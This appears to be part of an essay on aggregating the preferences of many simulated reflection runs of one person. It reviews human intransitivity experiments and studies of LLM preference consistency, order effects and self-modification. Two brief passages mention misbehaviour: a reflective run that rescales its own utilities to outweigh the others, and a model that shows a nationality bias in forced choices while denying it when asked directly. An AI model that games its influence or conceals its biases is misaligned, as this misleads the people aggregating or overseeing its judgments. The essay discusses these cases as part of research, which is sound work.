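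In 2011, Wei Dai objected to lukeprog that different people's utilities have no common scale. His argument starts from the standard theory, in which a person's preferences correspond to an infinite family of utility functions that differ in their unit and zero point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. A brain might use one of these functions internally, but Dai thought it would be morally indefensible to base the aggregation on that accident.

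Fred's runs seem better placed because they start from the same brain. They begin with the same internal numbers, and no other person loses influence if those numbers are large. But reflection may change the scale along with the values. In a sum over 101 runs, one run could undergo the self-modification that roystgnr described and multiply all its own utilities by 100. It would then count for as much as the other hundred together. The idealized selves may therefore lack a common scale even though they began as one person.

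The designer might try to restore the scale by choosing an outcome that every run can evaluate, such as one more year of healthy life for Fred, and measuring all other utilities in that unit. This works only if every run still gives the unit the same importance. If one run ends in a doctrine on which a year of life matters a tenth as much as before, all its other utilities will appear ten times as large. The method would then give extra weight to the runs that have moved furthest from Fred's present concerns.

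She could instead give each run's favourite option a score of 1 and its least favourite a score of 0, but the scores would depend on which options are on the list. Suppose 60 per cent of runs prefer C to A and 40 per cent prefer A to C. With only these two options, C scores 0.60 and A scores 0.40. Suppose a terrible option D is then added, and every run ranks it last. The runs that prefer C now give A 0.9, because A is nearly as good as C by comparison with D, and the runs that prefer A give C 0.4. A now scores 0.94 and C scores 0.76. Adding D reverses the result, so this method does not restore the independence that the Kemeny rule gave up.

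A common zero is a weaker requirement on the runs than a common unit. Each run could judge whether an option would be better or worse for Fred than his life at the time of the snapshot, and the designer could rank options by the share of runs that answer "better". Multiplying one run's utilities by 100 would not change the ranking, and adding D would not affect the comparison of A and C. But the method ties any two options that every run judges better, and a run that has come to see Fred's life at the snapshot as worthless would judge almost any option better.

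## Experiments on repeated answers from one person or one AI model

Nobody knows how often runs of one procedure would disagree, or how often their majorities would cycle. No published study appears to have simulated one person's reflection many times from the same starting point and compared the resulting orderings. The closest evidence comes from people and AI models that answered the same questions repeatedly, without long reflection between answers.

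### Cycles in one person's choices

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, asked 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off. The second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The first beats the second on intelligence and wealth, the second beats the third on intelligence and looks, and the third beats the first on looks and wealth. A student who decides by majority vote among the three criteria therefore chooses in a cycle, as 17 of the 62 students did. None chose in the opposite cycle. Careless answers should have produced both cycles about equally often, so the pattern probably reflects how the students compared the candidates.

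This experiment casts some doubt on the assumption that every run ends in an ordering. A simulated Fred who settles each comparison separately, by counting the points in favour, may end with a cycle instead of an ordering. However, each student compared each pair only once, so the experiment can't show whether the same person would answer the same way again.

In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky selected eight people who seemed prone to inconsistency from 18 volunteers and had each of them compare every pair of five gambles 20 times. He counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time, and he found cycles among these majority preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a person can produce such a cycle without ever being inconsistent. They imagine an academic who always meets her student at whichever of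 three places is nearest to the room where she has just taught. She teaches in three different rooms each week, and the distances from them rank the places in the same three orders as Fred's endings, so her choices form a majority cycle even though she follows a consistent ranking each time.

They therefore model one person's repeated choices as draws from a probability distribution over orderings, which has the same form as a run distribution. The probability of choosing x over y is the total probability of the orderings that put x above y. This implies the *triangle inequality*:

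P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose 90 per cent of the orderings put x above y and 90 per cent put y above z. Each condition fails in 10 per cent of the orderings, so at least 80 per cent satisfy both and therefore put x above z. Someone who chooses x over z only 70 per cent of the time violates the inequality, even though their majority choices form a transitive ranking. Conversely, with up to five options, if the choice probabilities satisfy every such inequality, some distribution over orderings can produce them.

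Fred's three endings satisfy the inequality although their majorities cycle. The probabilities of A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.65, 0.75 and 0.40, and 0.65 + 0.75 − 0.40 = 1. Starting from B or C also gives 1, and going round the cycle the other way gives 0. The example is exactly at the limit because each ending agrees with two of the three majority verdicts in the cycle, and no ordering can agree with all three. If C ranked above A with probability 0.65 instead of 0.60, with the other two probabilities unchanged, no run distribution could produce these probabilities.

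To test the model, Regenwetter and colleagues recruited 18 students without screening them. Each student compared gambles from three sets of five, two with cash prizes and one with goods such as coffees or paperbacks. They saw every pair 20 times, with other gambles in between so that they would not simply remember their earlier answers. Of the 54 data sets, only two violated the inequalities by more than chance could easily explain, and both came from the same student. A test at the 5 per cent level would wrongly reject the model in two or three of 54 data sets even if the model were always right. When the researchers reanalysed Tversky's data, only one of his eight participants clearly violated the model.

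They also put each student's first answers to all the pairs into one list, the second answers into another, and so on. Some students who fitted the model well had dozens of cyclic trios in these lists. The model predicts this many when a fresh draw decides each pair, so counting cycles can make a consistent but changeable person look irrational.

The results support treating a person's varying answers as draws from a set of orderings, but only for small gambles. They also don't show how likely each ordering is. If a person chooses each option half the time in all three pairs of A, B and C, half the draws may be A over B over C and the other half the exact reverse, or all six orderings may be equally likely. With an odd number of draws, majority preferences never cycle in the first case but sometimes do in the second.

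Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* reviews six replications of Tversky's task and reports that many individuals' majority choices cycled in predictable ways. Butler and Pogrebna's *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2018) uses lotteries inspired by a paradox in which each of three lotteries is likely to pay more than the next, and the third is likely to pay more than the first. For example, suppose one lottery pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, a second pays 1, 6 or 8, and a third pays 3, 5 or 7. The first then pays more than the second with probability 5/9, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. With lotteries of this kind, a cycle could be the most common pattern of choices, even after the researchers considered explanations based on changeable but transitive preferences. Cycles therefore depend heavily on the options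 offered, and an experimenter can find cycles by looking for difficult trios.

### AI models that answer many times

A large language model normally generates each piece of text by drawing at random from the probabilities it calculates for the possible next pieces. Researchers can restart it from the same state, so its answers can be independent draws, as runs of an idealization procedure should be. But the answer is often a single letter with no reasoning before it, and any values it expresses are the model's, not those of a person whose reflection it is simulating.

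Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and various sizes of Llama and Qwen, which of two outcomes they would prefer. In most experiments they put each question to the model ten times, and they presented the options in both orders. They then gave each outcome x a utility that varies randomly around a mean μₓ with variance σₓ², so that

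P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula can't reproduce a majority cycle, because x beats y more than half the time exactly when its mean is higher. It nevertheless predicted the choices of larger models increasingly well. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen trios formed a cycle, compared with 25 per cent for a model that answered by tossing coins.

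Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the fitting with seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. On average, one ranking per topic predicts 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. However, random trios are an easy test because many of the outcomes differ greatly in value.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. The researchers asked GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4 which of two moral violations was worse, using seven categories of violation, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's probabilities for its first token, rather than sampling answers. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 12 sets of comparisons for each model and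 60 in total.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers formed a single ranking of the seven categories. In the other 24 (40 per cent), they contained at least one cycle. This is not far above the maximum of 35 per cent possible with a cycle rate of 1 per cent per trio, since seven categories contain 35 trios and one cyclic trio is enough to rule out a single ranking. If coin tosses decided the answers, only about one set in 400 would form a single ranking.

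The rankings were seldom decisive. Only eight sets had a probability of at least 0.9 for every pair in the direction of the ranking, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets were compatible with any mixture of orderings, which is a worse result for the idea of a run distribution. A set can fail this test and still have a majority ranking, as the case with 90, 90 and 70 per cent shows. Because the probabilities are exact, sampling error cannot explain even a narrow failure. But the models answered each pair separately. If a designer asks every run for a complete ranking, the outputs satisfy the triangle inequalities automatically, although the consistency may then come from the format of the question.

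### One noisy ordering or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether a model's inconsistent answers come from noise around one ordering or from several orderings. They repeatedly asked seven models to compare 50 items in each of four areas. One area was dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people, and two were purely factual.

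The first test uses *strong stochastic transitivity*. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, this condition requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. In nearly every case, the models violated it too severely for ordinary noise to explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same. Some violations were full cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

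Strong transitivity can fail without a cycle. If A beats B and B beats C 90 per cent of the time each, and A beats C 85 per cent of the time, strong transitivity fails, but the majority ranking is still A, then B, then C. The test also assumes that the noise is equally large for every option. The formula in *Utility Engineering* allows unequal noise, so choices that follow it can violate strong transitivity even when they come from a single underlying ranking.

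Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of several noisy orderings and calculated the effective number of orderings in it. This number is exp(−Σ πₖ log πₖ), where πₖ is the weight of ordering k. It equals 1 when one ordering has all the weight, and it would be about 2.9 for Fred's three endings.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
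| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Several models thus have about as much spread on moral dilemmas as Fred does, while Gemma 4 has a single ordering. (The moral figure for Qwen 2.5 is unreliable because the fitting did not converge properly.) Cities have only one correct ranking by population, yet the cities column shows that OLMo's answers needed almost five orderings, so several orderings need not mean several sets of values. A mixture may represent different ways of making mistakes, so a designer who finds three clusters among Fred's runs can't assume that each is a settled outlook.

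### Variation that comes from the set-up

Repeated sampling measures only how much answers vary when the question stays the same. Wasson and colleagues also reversed the order in which each pair of violations appeared. This reversal changed the model's ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation before the reversal and as the second-least serious after it. Averaging over all severities and both orders produced a consistent ranking for four of the five models, but for at least three of those four, it matched no ranking from any individual set.

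The format of a survey can matter as much. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 180 opinion questions. They set the models' randomness to its minimum, then reversed the order of the possible answers or asked for a number instead of the answer's text. The resulting shifts were often larger than the typical difference between people in different countries. In a separate task about job applications, asking for reasons first significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions, which suggests that answers given without reflection are a poor guide to answers given after it.

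They also revisited a finding from *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. When they removed the neutral answer, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they allowed it, the model chose "no preference" in every comparison. *Utility Engineering* had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a model may deny a bias when asked directly but show one in forced choices. But it also reported that when GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often picked the option labelled "A" whichever outcome that was, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked "B". The paper interprets this as a way of expressing indifference when the format forbids it. Averaging over both orders makes such a pair look evenly split, although chance plays almost no part in the answers. Arrow's framework allows ties, and a designer who forbids them may create disagreement between runs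 that have no preference.

Some changes of format have little effect. In the same study, the fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across seven languages, different wordings and different labels for the options. But the correlation over 500 outcomes can be high even if some outcomes of similar value switch order, and these reversals are the most likely to cause cycles. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) also reports that models' rankings of countries change with deployment context.

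### Reflection from several starts

The closest experiment to repeated reflection is *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), which covers 54 runs of iterative self-modification, nine for each of six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It classifies the values expressed in the prompts from these runs, including the final prompts. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of the nine runs of every model, and no model developed a value oriented towards deception or power-seeking.

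That is some evidence of a common core, but a list of values is not an ordering. Two runs that both endorse honesty and curiosity may disagree about which matters more when the two values conflict. A value that appears in five of nine runs may be missing from the other four. The models were also changing themselves rather than working out what a particular person would want.

Debates between models provide weaker evidence because they involve different models that influence each other, not independent runs of one model. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) finds that models that come to agree about who is to blame in a moral dispute also tend to appeal to more similar values, some of them adopted from their opponents. Researchers have also used simulations to study when different individuals' reflective equilibria converge, but according to *Self-Improvement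 as Coherence Optimization* (2026), those studies used formal logic or simple classifiers.

### From repeated answers to run distributions

If reflection behaved like these answers, Fred's runs would mostly agree about options of very different value and disagree about close moral trade-offs. Majority cycles would be rare among randomly chosen sets of three options but might be fairly common in longer lists of competing values. However, reflection might remove disagreements that rest on hasty answers, or turn small differences into rival doctrines, as Yudkowsky expected for some choices.

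The results on format suggest that a designer should vary more than the random seed. Suppose 95 per cent of Fred's runs rank A above B when the procedure presents the case for A first, but only 5 per cent do when it presents the case for B first. A thousand runs with the case for A first would make Fred's preference for A look nearly settled, and another thousand in the same order would give about the same result. Five hundred runs with each order would split about evenly, and comparing the two halves would show that the order of the arguments caused almost all the disagreement between runs.
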